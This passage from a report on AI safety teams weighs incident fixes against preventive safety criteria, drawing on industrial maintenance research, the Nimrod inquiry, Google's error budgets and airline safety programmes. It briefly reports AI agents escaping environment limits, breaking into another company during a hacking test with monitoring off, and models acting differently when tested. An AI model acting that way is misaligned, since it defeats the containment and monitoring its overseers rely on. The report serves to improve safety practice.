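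A team at Du Pont turned a model of the problem into a role-playing game that took staff through several years of maintenance decisions in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20 percent. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, the time between failures rose by 5 percent with each doubling, and costs rose by 7 percent.

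BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but the refinery kept at it, and the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Repenning and Sterman report gains worth $43 million a year from a programme that cost $320,000 a year. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years but had believed there was no time to fix it.

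These numbers are impressive, but they don't come from an experiment. Nobody assigned the Du Pont plants at random, so the better-run ones may have joined first. BP announced during the programme that it would close the Lima refinery, and the people who stayed had an unusually strong reason to make it succeed. The Lima figures also come mostly from conference presentations about the programme. The butane story is probably the most useful part for an AI team, because it suggests looking first for improvements that staff already know how to make.

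### The tipping point

*Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) uses a simulation to examine when a team fails to recover from a temporary overload. The simulated company launches one product a year and works on each product for two years. Preparation in the first year reduces the number of design errors in the second. When engineers are scarce, the company assigns them to the product closest to launch. Repenning raised the workload for a single year and then returned it to normal. The company recovered from a 20 percent increase, but after a 25 percent increase it went on skipping preparation and repairing errors indefinitely.

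The simplified form of his model can be applied to an AI team, using numbers invented here. The team has 100 engineer-weeks for each model release. Safety work on the current model initially takes 54 engineer-weeks, but a share *p* of it fails and must be repeated. Repeated work fails at the same rate, so the total is 54/(1 − *p*) engineer-weeks. Preparing criteria for the next model takes another 30. The value of *p* is 20 percent if the team completed all the preparation for the current model during the previous release, and 50 percent if it did none.

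A team that always prepares needs 67.5 + 30 = 97.5 engineer-weeks, which is within its capacity. A team that never prepares needs 108 engineer-weeks for the current model alone. The table shows a team that has always prepared until one release brings more first-pass work than usual. From the next release on, first-pass work is back to 54 engineer-weeks.

| Release | Preparation completed, if release 1 has 70 weeks of first-pass work | If release 1 has 75 weeks |
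|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 21% |
| 2 | 45% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 65% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

If more than one-third of the preparation is done, the team recovers, though this takes eight more releases; otherwise, preparation eventually falls to zero. A difference of five engineer-weeks in a single release is enough to change the outcome.

The less spare capacity a team has, the more easily it falls into permanent repair work. This team would recover from any temporary overload if it had 110 engineer-weeks per release, but with 95 it would fall into permanent repair work even without an overload. Repenning concludes more generally that the more fully a company uses its engineers, the smaller the shock it can absorb.

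The trap also requires preparation to save more time than it takes. Here, 30 engineer-weeks of preparation save 40.5 engineer-weeks of later work. If complete preparation cut the failure share only from 50 to 40 percent, it would save 18 engineer-weeks, and a team considering only its own time would be right to skip it. Repenning could rely on earlier studies showing that early design work saves more time than it takes, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI safety criteria.

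### Who gets the credit

The title of Repenning and Sterman's paper comes from an engineer at a car company explaining why people there preferred last-minute rescues to prevention. A project leader told the researchers that he owed his position to programmes he had delivered under duress. When people like him reach senior management, they tend to promote others like themselves. Staff also learn to hide trouble. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club", because each hid defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first.

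Politicians face similar incentives, and the data on them are much better. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal spending on natural disasters in each county with the county's vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief paid after a disaster from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

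Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage over the next four years by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. That is $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting later years as well, they put the return at about $15 per dollar. Yet before the 1988 election, the government spent only 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents. Excluding grants to fire departments, which were mostly a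 response to terrorism, the 2004 figure was less than 1 cent.

The statistical margin around the $7.37 estimate runs from roughly $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar might have achieved less, since the government presumably chose the most valuable projects first. They don't claim to know the right balance between relief and preparedness.

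Later research questions whether voters are the obstacle. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in which legislators typically underestimated how much the public wanted preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes other research that traced opposition to a lack of information about the benefits rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters. If the same is true of AI companies, an assurance team might win support for criteria by showing executives what the criteria have prevented. This is hard because a prevented incident leaves no record, but a blocked attempt does, so the team can report when a containment test stops an agent.

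### Limits of the comparison with AI laboratories

None of this research looked at an AI company, and the comparison is weak in several places.

An incident fix closes a route for good, provided nobody reopens it, whereas replacing a pump seal with an identical one leaves a plant no safer than before. A team that only fixes incidents therefore builds up some protection, which the capability trap does not allow for. In the security models where reacting to attacks is rational, the whole advantage of reacting comes from this kind of learning.

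Improvements may also last longer in a refinery than in AI assurance. Repenning and Sterman note that improvements become obsolete sooner in organisations whose products and staff change quickly, and that improving a complex process such as product development can take several years. If a criterion takes a year to save as much work as it required, but new models make it out of date in six months, the favourable version of the cycle never starts.

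Pumps fail often, so the staff at Lima could see their progress. A team that works on rare, severe failures may see no change in its incident count for years, whether its criteria are excellent or useless. But unlike Repenning's simulated company, an AI developer can delay its work, as OpenAI did after its September incident. Repenning's result depends on fixed dates and on giving priority to the product closest to launch, and a developer willing to delay can avoid both.

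The arithmetic of a fixed number of engineers carries over best. It applies to any team where incidents take priority over other work and skipping prevention leads to more incidents.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry.

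The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for it about 18 months before the accident, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He considered it the best opportunity anyone had to prevent the accident. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

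According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They were writing down a conclusion they already held, so the task became paperwork and box-ticking.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if the fleet had never had such a fire, the 3/*N* rule would allow an annual chance of one as high as 10 percent. The safety case was supposed to identify dangers that the flying record could not show, but the people who wrote it used that record as a reason not to look hard.

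Safety cases have not failed everywhere, and Nimrod alone can't show how often they do. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* points out that the British military had required them only since 2002. The Nimrod failure is still a serious warning for AI teams, because the ordinary signs of progress would not have revealed it. People were working, the document was growing, and an outside adviser was taking part.

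A team busy with repairs can produce the same sort of paperwork. One company in Repenning and Sterman's research spent millions on a disciplined new design process while asking for 50 percent more output within two years. Its engineers had no time to learn the process, so they worked around it to meet their deadlines and pretended to follow it. A manager who gives an overloaded AI team a long list of new criteria without removing other work should expect something similar.

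### Criticisms of AI safety cases, and the replies

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that rest on tests just before release. They think AI developers risk repeating a mistake that safety engineers call paper safety. By the time of those tests, the developer has already chosen the training data, the model's design and the rewards, and is unlikely to undo those choices because of an argument written at the end. The Nimrod safety case was extremely late, since work on it began decades after the aircraft was designed.

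They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template for an AI safety case includes the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and supports it directly with test results, without explaining why those results establish the claim. The equivalent for the escaped agent would be to cite 3,000 clean attempts as proof of containment without saying why a real agent would try the same things as the test.

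According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue that its system is safe may well stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

They reply that maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life would produce that evidence. Before development starts, managers would consider whether a planned design might, for example, perform better but hide its reasoning. During training, engineers might change the data to limit what a model can learn about weapons. This answers the complaint about lateness, and OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs partly follow this approach. The approach does less about the bias that Greenblatt describes, since people can argue at any stage for a conclusion they already hold.

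As a remedy, Haddon-Cave proposed a shorter, home-grown document called a risk case. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea.

#### Whether the methods suit very capable systems

A capable model may recognise a test and act differently in it, so the evidence in its safety case can be misleading in a way that aircraft engineers never have to consider, since a fuel pipe behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, told an interviewer that alignment is a problem of science, not engineering, because nobody yet knows how to do it. If he is right, a through-life safety case for a very capable model could be honest and thorough and still lack its main argument.

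That isn't a reason to abandon the method, because a case that states which step nobody can support is useful to a person deciding whether to go ahead. The case becomes dangerous if the team tries to support that step with whatever evidence is easiest to collect.

#### Standards that nobody outside can see

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around the limits of its environment. Some weeks after the pause, it had restored limited access, which it justified by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. New monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity.

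An outside critic objected that OpenAI had never published the standard that the monitoring had to meet. Even if the company followed its procedure perfectly, the public would not know whether the monitoring was good enough. One day after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This happened during a test of hacking ability, for which the new monitoring had been switched off, so the standard did not cover this failure, however good it was.

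The proposed remedy is to publish criteria before making the decision they govern. This stops a company from adjusting the standard to fit the result. It also lets outsiders notice what the standard leaves out, and somebody might have asked about hacking tests. Companies have reasons to resist, including that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A published test is also easier to game. A developer can reduce that problem by publishing the requirement and threshold but keeping the individual test cases private.

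#### Outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should check developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second gives auditors more access and makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and the paper calls for the leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

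Two of their recommendations directly address the problems at Nimrod. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, not only a model or a document. They would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. If AISI's decision to allow internet access in its hacking tests had carried such a condition, it would have lapsed when much stronger models arrived.

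The proposal has limits. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser can be present and make no difference. Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits could become another box-ticking exercise. They suggest a body to audit the auditors, and they want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Audits also take up the time of the people being audited, which leaves a team of eight with fewer engineer-weeks for everything else.

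### Robinson's argument about safety culture

When Robinson left OpenAI, he published an essay, quoted at length by the blogger Zvi, arguing that the industry has to look beyond specific rules and new laws to its culture. Robinson had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports on 12 major launches, so he was criticising a system of rules he had helped build. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. As far as he knows, in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

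Zvi adds that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism substantial and correct, and said that safety practices that had worked for the models of a year earlier were no longer enough. Zvi thinks even the culture Robinson describes would not be enough for systems far more capable than people.

Both kinds of work need people who want to find problems. Without them, a criterion becomes a form to complete, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft, and an engineer fixing an incident who only wants to close the ticket will remove whichever cause is quickest to remove and skip the look-back review.

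Miles Brundage, lead author of the audit proposal, wrote in reply to Robinson's essay that he regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step and learning from what happens. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up releases without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, calling the approach a massive success that would itself reveal when further scaling had become too dangerous. That defence works only if the developer and everyone else survive the failure that reveals the danger.

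Nimrod complicates Robinson's remedy of bringing in expertise from other fields, though that expertise would probably help AI companies. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had plenty of people who knew how to keep aircraft flying, but their safety case still missed the fire risk. The inquiry found deeper causes, which Haddon-Cave (2013) described in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* as organisational and managerial, starting with a failure of leadership, culture and priorities.

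Repenning and Sterman also give a reason to be cautious about the word "culture". The managers they interviewed often blamed failed improvements on engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said they had been given no time. A company that responds to Robinson with lectures about attitude, without changing deadlines or promotions, would repeat the managers' mistake. At Du Pont and Lima, attitudes changed along with the work people had time to do.

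### Signs of each extreme

The signs in the left column come mainly from Repenning and Sterman's interviews, and those in the right column mainly from the Nimrod inquiry and the criticisms of AI safety cases. Nobody has tested these signs on AI teams, so applying them there is a matter of judgement.

| Where to look | Fixes are taking all the capacity | Criteria are taking all the capacity |
|---|---|---|
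| Incident records | Variants of closed incidents keep arriving | Known gaps stay open while people work on documents |
| Schedule | The team postpones the same criterion at every release | The team finishes the safety case after managers have made the decision |
| Gates | Managers grant exceptions because a launch is close | No run or release has ever failed |
| Investigations | They stop at the nearest cause, and nobody does the look-back review | Nobody can name a hazard that the safety case revealed |
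| Promotions | They go to people who rescue launches | They go to people who deliver documents on time |
| What people say | "We don't have time to find out why" | "It's safe anyway" |

A single sign proves little. If a gate has never failed an environment, the engineers may be preparing well. The team can check by secretly putting a known fault into one environment and seeing whether the gate catches it. Variants are more informative when the team counts them as a share of all incidents, because better monitoring raises the total number detected. A low incident total is the least reliable sign, because the team may have prevented most failures, its monitors may be missing them, or its engineers may have learned to keep quiet until they have a solution.

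## Rules for setting and revising the split

A team may be months behind by the time the signs of either extreme are obvious. Some organisations decide part of the split in advance, so that engineers don't have to argue for the time in a busy week. Google limits how much operational work the engineers who run its services may do, and US airlines rank safety measures by the risk they remove and what they cost. An AI team could adapt both approaches.

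### Google's cap on operational work

Site reliability engineering is Google's approach to running large online services. Its engineers answer alerts, handle requests and do manual tasks, but they also write software that makes such work unnecessary. Google's *Introduction* to the approach caps operational work at 50 percent of their time, because this work grows with the service and a team with no time to automate it would have to keep adding people. Google's *Eliminating Toil* warns that routine work can quickly fill everyone's time if nobody limits it.

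Google measures how its engineers spend their time. When operational work exceeds half of that time, managers pass the excess back to the product's developers, by reassigning bugs to them or putting them on call, until the load falls to 50 percent. They can also add staff without giving the team more to operate. Passing work back gives developers a reason to build services that need less attention. Because operational work comes in bursts, Google averages the share over a few quarters or a year. In its surveys, the average was about 33 percent, although some engineers reported none and others 80 percent.

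Google also aims for no more than two events per on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours, so that the engineer has time to restore the service and investigate the cause. With one engineer always on call in 12-hour shifts, that limit allows about 1,460 events a year. At that rate, the 20,000 incidents in the earlier triage example would take nearly 14 years, so an AI team would have to group its reports before applying such a limit.

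Passing work back suits AI teams fairly well. A research group that owns a leaky test environment can often repair it, and will probably build the next one more carefully. Investigations are harder to hand over because few people have the skills to do them. A gap that could lead to severe harm can't stay open while managers decide who should fix it.

A more basic problem is that the cap doesn't clearly include or exclude incident fixes. Google calls routine operational work toil, and a task is probably toil if it is repetitive and leaves the service no better than before. Checking the hundredth false alarm is toil, but blocking the package server isn't, because the block remains in place. An AI team could therefore count its fixes as engineering and stay within the cap without ever writing a criterion, so it needs a separate minimum for criteria.

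Google has another rule that deals directly with classes of failure. It sets a reliability target for each service and treats the permitted failures as an "error budget". A service that must be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for about four minutes in four weeks. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* contains two triggers:

- If one incident uses more than 20 percent of a four-week budget, the team must hold a postmortem and give top priority to at least one action that addresses the root cause.
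- If one class of outage uses more than 20 percent of a quarter's budget, the team must make that class a top priority in the next quarter's plan.

With a 99.99 percent reliability target, the first trigger is about 48 seconds of downtime and the second is about two and a half minutes. Several outages too small to matter individually can therefore lead to work on the whole class. An AI team could use the same rule for failures it can tolerate, such as agents that crash their own test environments. It would make no sense to set an allowance for break-ins at other companies. Google considers 100 percent the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

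### How US airlines chose their safety measures

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In 1997 the government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years. Robert Matthews of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who took part in the work, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007):

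1. CAST compiled a baseline of accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and assigned each to one type.
2. For each type, an analysis team reconstructed the sequence of events in well-documented accidents and listed the problems, including some that the official reports had not noted.
3. The team proposed remedies for each problem and scored how effective they would be. The first team studied ten accidents in which crews had flown aircraft that were under control into the ground, and came up with 106 remedies.
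4. An implementation team asked whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable on time, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. It combined the best into a few projects.
5. A permanent group weighted every accident in the data by severity, estimated how far each project would have reduced the risk of each accident, and compared the total with the cost.

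According to CAST, its teams proposed more than 900 remedies and ended up with 70 measures. Matthews reports that the plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. CAST left out proposals that would have been very expensive and added little safety. Weighing cost against safety this way is much like the earlier calculation of loss avoided per engineer-week, but in dollars. Scoring every project against the same accidents also shows when two projects would have prevented the same crash.

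Fatal accidents did become much rarer, but the published figures measure different things.

| Source | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |
| CAST | Fatal accident rate, averaged over five years | 1996 to 2007 | 82% |
| AeroSafety World | Fatality risk, by CAST's own estimate of its measures' effect | To late 2007 | 73% |
| CAST | Fatality risk, as projected from its measures | By 2020 | 74% |

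It is hard to say how much of this CAST achieved, partly because there was no comparison group of airlines that carried on as before. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as CAST. The work also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The accident rate fell by more than the drop in fatality risk that CAST expected from its whole plan, even though 23 of the plan's 70 measures were unfinished. Accident rate and fatality risk aren't the same, but the difference suggests that other changes helped.

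As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to learn from, so it began to analyse incidents and set up a system for sharing data from ordinary flights. By 2018 the system drew on operators responsible for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations. The FAA reports that this data led to CAST's 22 most recent measures. Some of the data showed that an earlier safety measure, cockpit alarms that warn of nearby terrain, was going off when pilots thought there was no danger, and that pilots had started to take the alarms less seriously. CAST worked out what set off the unnecessary alarms and introduced two measures that reduced them.

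Collecting such data doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that safety data already showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there, but the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time. A team that records near misses therefore also needs a rule for when they require work.

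An AI team could copy CAST's scoring in an afternoon, by listing its past incidents and estimating how many each proposed criterion would have stopped. The results will go out of date sooner than CAST's did, because airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, while a model may be in use for only a year. The team should score the criteria again for each new model and include invented cases, since past incidents don't cover abilities that earlier models lacked.

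AI companies also share much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it found few details of how they use the agreement.

### What the law already requires

Developers of the most capable models have to do both kinds of work. California's SB-53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for incident reports and a safety framework. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table gives the California deadlines as enacted in 2025 and the EU deadlines as the Future of Life Institute summarised them late that year.

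| | California's SB-53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Later reports | No fixed schedule | Every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| Framework | The developer must write it, follow it and publish it, and must define thresholds for catastrophic risk | The developer must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |

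The reporting duties set a minimum for incident work. Under the Code, a report has to cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, so restarting the system isn't enough. An incident that took 20 weeks to resolve would need a first report, about four updates and a final report. At two days each, these would take nearly two and a half engineer-weeks, not counting repairs. Because the updates stop when the developer resolves the incident, a busy team may be tempted to declare it resolved as soon as a narrow fix is in place.

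The framework duties set a minimum for criteria. The Code, as METR reproduces it, requires a developer to define at least one level of risk that its own model has not yet reached, although other companies' models may have. Signatories must also look for serious incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, so they already have to follow what happens at other companies.

One document can contain both sets of rules. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, describes both longer-term solutions to the root causes of incidents and risk tiers. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting it might no longer hold. A team could check those conditions at every review.

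These minimums require little in everyday work. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Under SB-53, a reportable incident typically involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which means many escapes from test environments would not count. Neither set of rules specifies how many engineers a developer should assign to either kind of work.

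### A procedure for an AI team

The following procedure combines these rules with the evidence in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its percentages are starting points.

1. Close any open gap that could lead to severe harm at once, whatever the quarterly plan says. If the repair will take time, stop the runs or withdraw the tool that makes the harm possible.
2. Keep operational work, such as triage, investigations, alerts and reports, below 50 percent of the team's time. Reserve at least 30 percent for building and maintaining criteria. Spend the rest on whichever fixes or criteria avoid the most loss per engineer-week.
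3. If urgent work uses up reserved time, return that time in the next quarter. If this happens two quarters in a row, hand repairs to the groups that own the affected systems, add staff, or delay the next model.
4. Draft a criterion within two weeks of any of three triggers: a severe incident, a repeat, or a match at another developer.
5. Review the split every quarter, and whenever a more capable model arrives.

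The minimum in step 2 is below Google's 50 percent because Google's figure covers all lasting improvements, while this one covers only criteria. A team with few incidents should reserve more.

In step 4, a near miss that could have caused severe harm counts as a severe incident. A repeat is a second incident in the same failure class, including a variant. A match is an incident elsewhere that could also have happened here, for example because both developers use the same supplier of test environments. The draft criterion needs only a boundary, a requirement, a test and a cost estimate. If the trigger was severe, the team then builds the criterion. Otherwise, the team weighs the draft against other criteria for the reserved time, because building a criterion after every repeat would soon leave the team with more than it could maintain.

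The quarterly review should also remove tests. Google describes traditional operations teams whose launch reviews can include a check for every problem that ever caused an outage. Developers then call their launches "incremental updates" to avoid the review. Once a containment standard covers a route, the team may be able to drop some of the separate checks for that route.

### Measures that should move the split

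| Measure | How to calculate it | What to do if it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate | Incidents in classes where the team has already made a fix, divided by all incidents | Widen the fixes or write a criterion for the class |
| Uncovered share | Incidents that no existing criterion covered, divided by all incidents | Move time to new criteria |
| Age of unfinished actions | Days since the team agreed to each action, with severe gaps listed separately | Move time to fixes, or take on less new work |
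| False-alarm rate | Mistaken alerts and gate failures, divided by all alerts and gate failures | Repair existing tests before adding more |

The first two measures are most useful together. If most repeats aren't covered by a criterion, the team needs to write one. If a criterion already covers them, that criterion isn't working, and adding another may not help.

A team can improve all four numbers without making anything safer. It can define classes so narrowly that nothing repeats, write vague criteria that seem to cover everything, close actions it hasn't finished, or make its monitors less sensitive. It should therefore finalize the list of classes before the quarter starts and ask someone outside the team to recheck a sample of incidents and closed actions.

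### One quarterly review

In an invented example, a team of eight had 100 engineer-weeks in a quarter after holidays. It planned to spend 30 of them on category-level criteria but spent only 18.

| Work | Last quarter's plan | Last quarter's actual | Next quarter's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational work | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Incident fixes | 30 | 36 | 17 |
| Criteria | 30 | 18 | 42 |

Fixes took much of the time meant for criteria, but a 50 percent cap on operational work would not have raised any concern, because the team stayed below it.

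The measures for the quarter were as follows:

- The repeat rate was 35 percent, or 14 of 40 incidents, compared with 8 of 40 in the previous quarter.
- The uncovered share was 55 percent, or 22 of 40 incidents.
- The team had 25 unfinished actions, with a median age of 70 days. One, aged 41 days, was to replace a password that would let an agent move real money.
- The false-alarm rate was 90 percent, or 560 of 620 alerts and gate failures. At an hour each, the false alarms took 14 engineer-weeks.

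The team deals with the payment password first. It disables the account that day and sets aside two weeks to give the affected systems a safer way to pay. Under step 1, this should have happened 41 days earlier, so the team also finds out why nobody did it.

The rise in the repeat rate could easily be chance, because there were so few incidents. But nine of the 14 repeats involved passwords that agents had found in files, and so did the payment gap. No criterion covers this class of problem, so the team allots 24 weeks to one that requires keeping passwords out of any file an agent can read, with a test that searches for them before each run.

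Existing criteria covered the other 18 incidents but did not prevent them. In 11 cases an engineer had exempted the environment from the containment test, and in seven the test had passed an environment it should have failed. Ending most exemptions and improving the test will take eight weeks.

The team spends four more weeks adjusting its monitors to halve the false alarms. Before using the new settings, it replays old incidents to check that the monitors still catch them. If the adjustment is ready after four weeks, it will save about five engineer-weeks in the rest of the quarter, so the team cuts planned operational work from 46 engineer-weeks to 41. The team uses the last six weeks of the criteria time for spending limits on agents with payment tools, a class in which it has had no incident.

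The 42 weeks for criteria are the 30-week minimum plus the 12 weeks that urgent work took last quarter. This leaves 17 weeks for fixes, including the two for the payment gap. If fixes again require 36 weeks, the team is 19 weeks short. It then hands 12 weeks of repairs to the research groups that own the environments and postpones the seven weeks of fixes that would prevent the least loss.

If the emergency were larger and closing the payment gap took 25 weeks, the team would drop its 15 weeks of other fixes and take eight weeks from criteria work, which would still leave 34 weeks for criteria.

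At the next review, the team should look first at the password incidents. If the criterion took effect halfway through the quarter and stopped nearly all of them after that, there should be about four or five, mostly from the first half. Another nine would suggest that the boundary is wrong or the test doesn't work, and the team should find out which before allocating more time to criteria.
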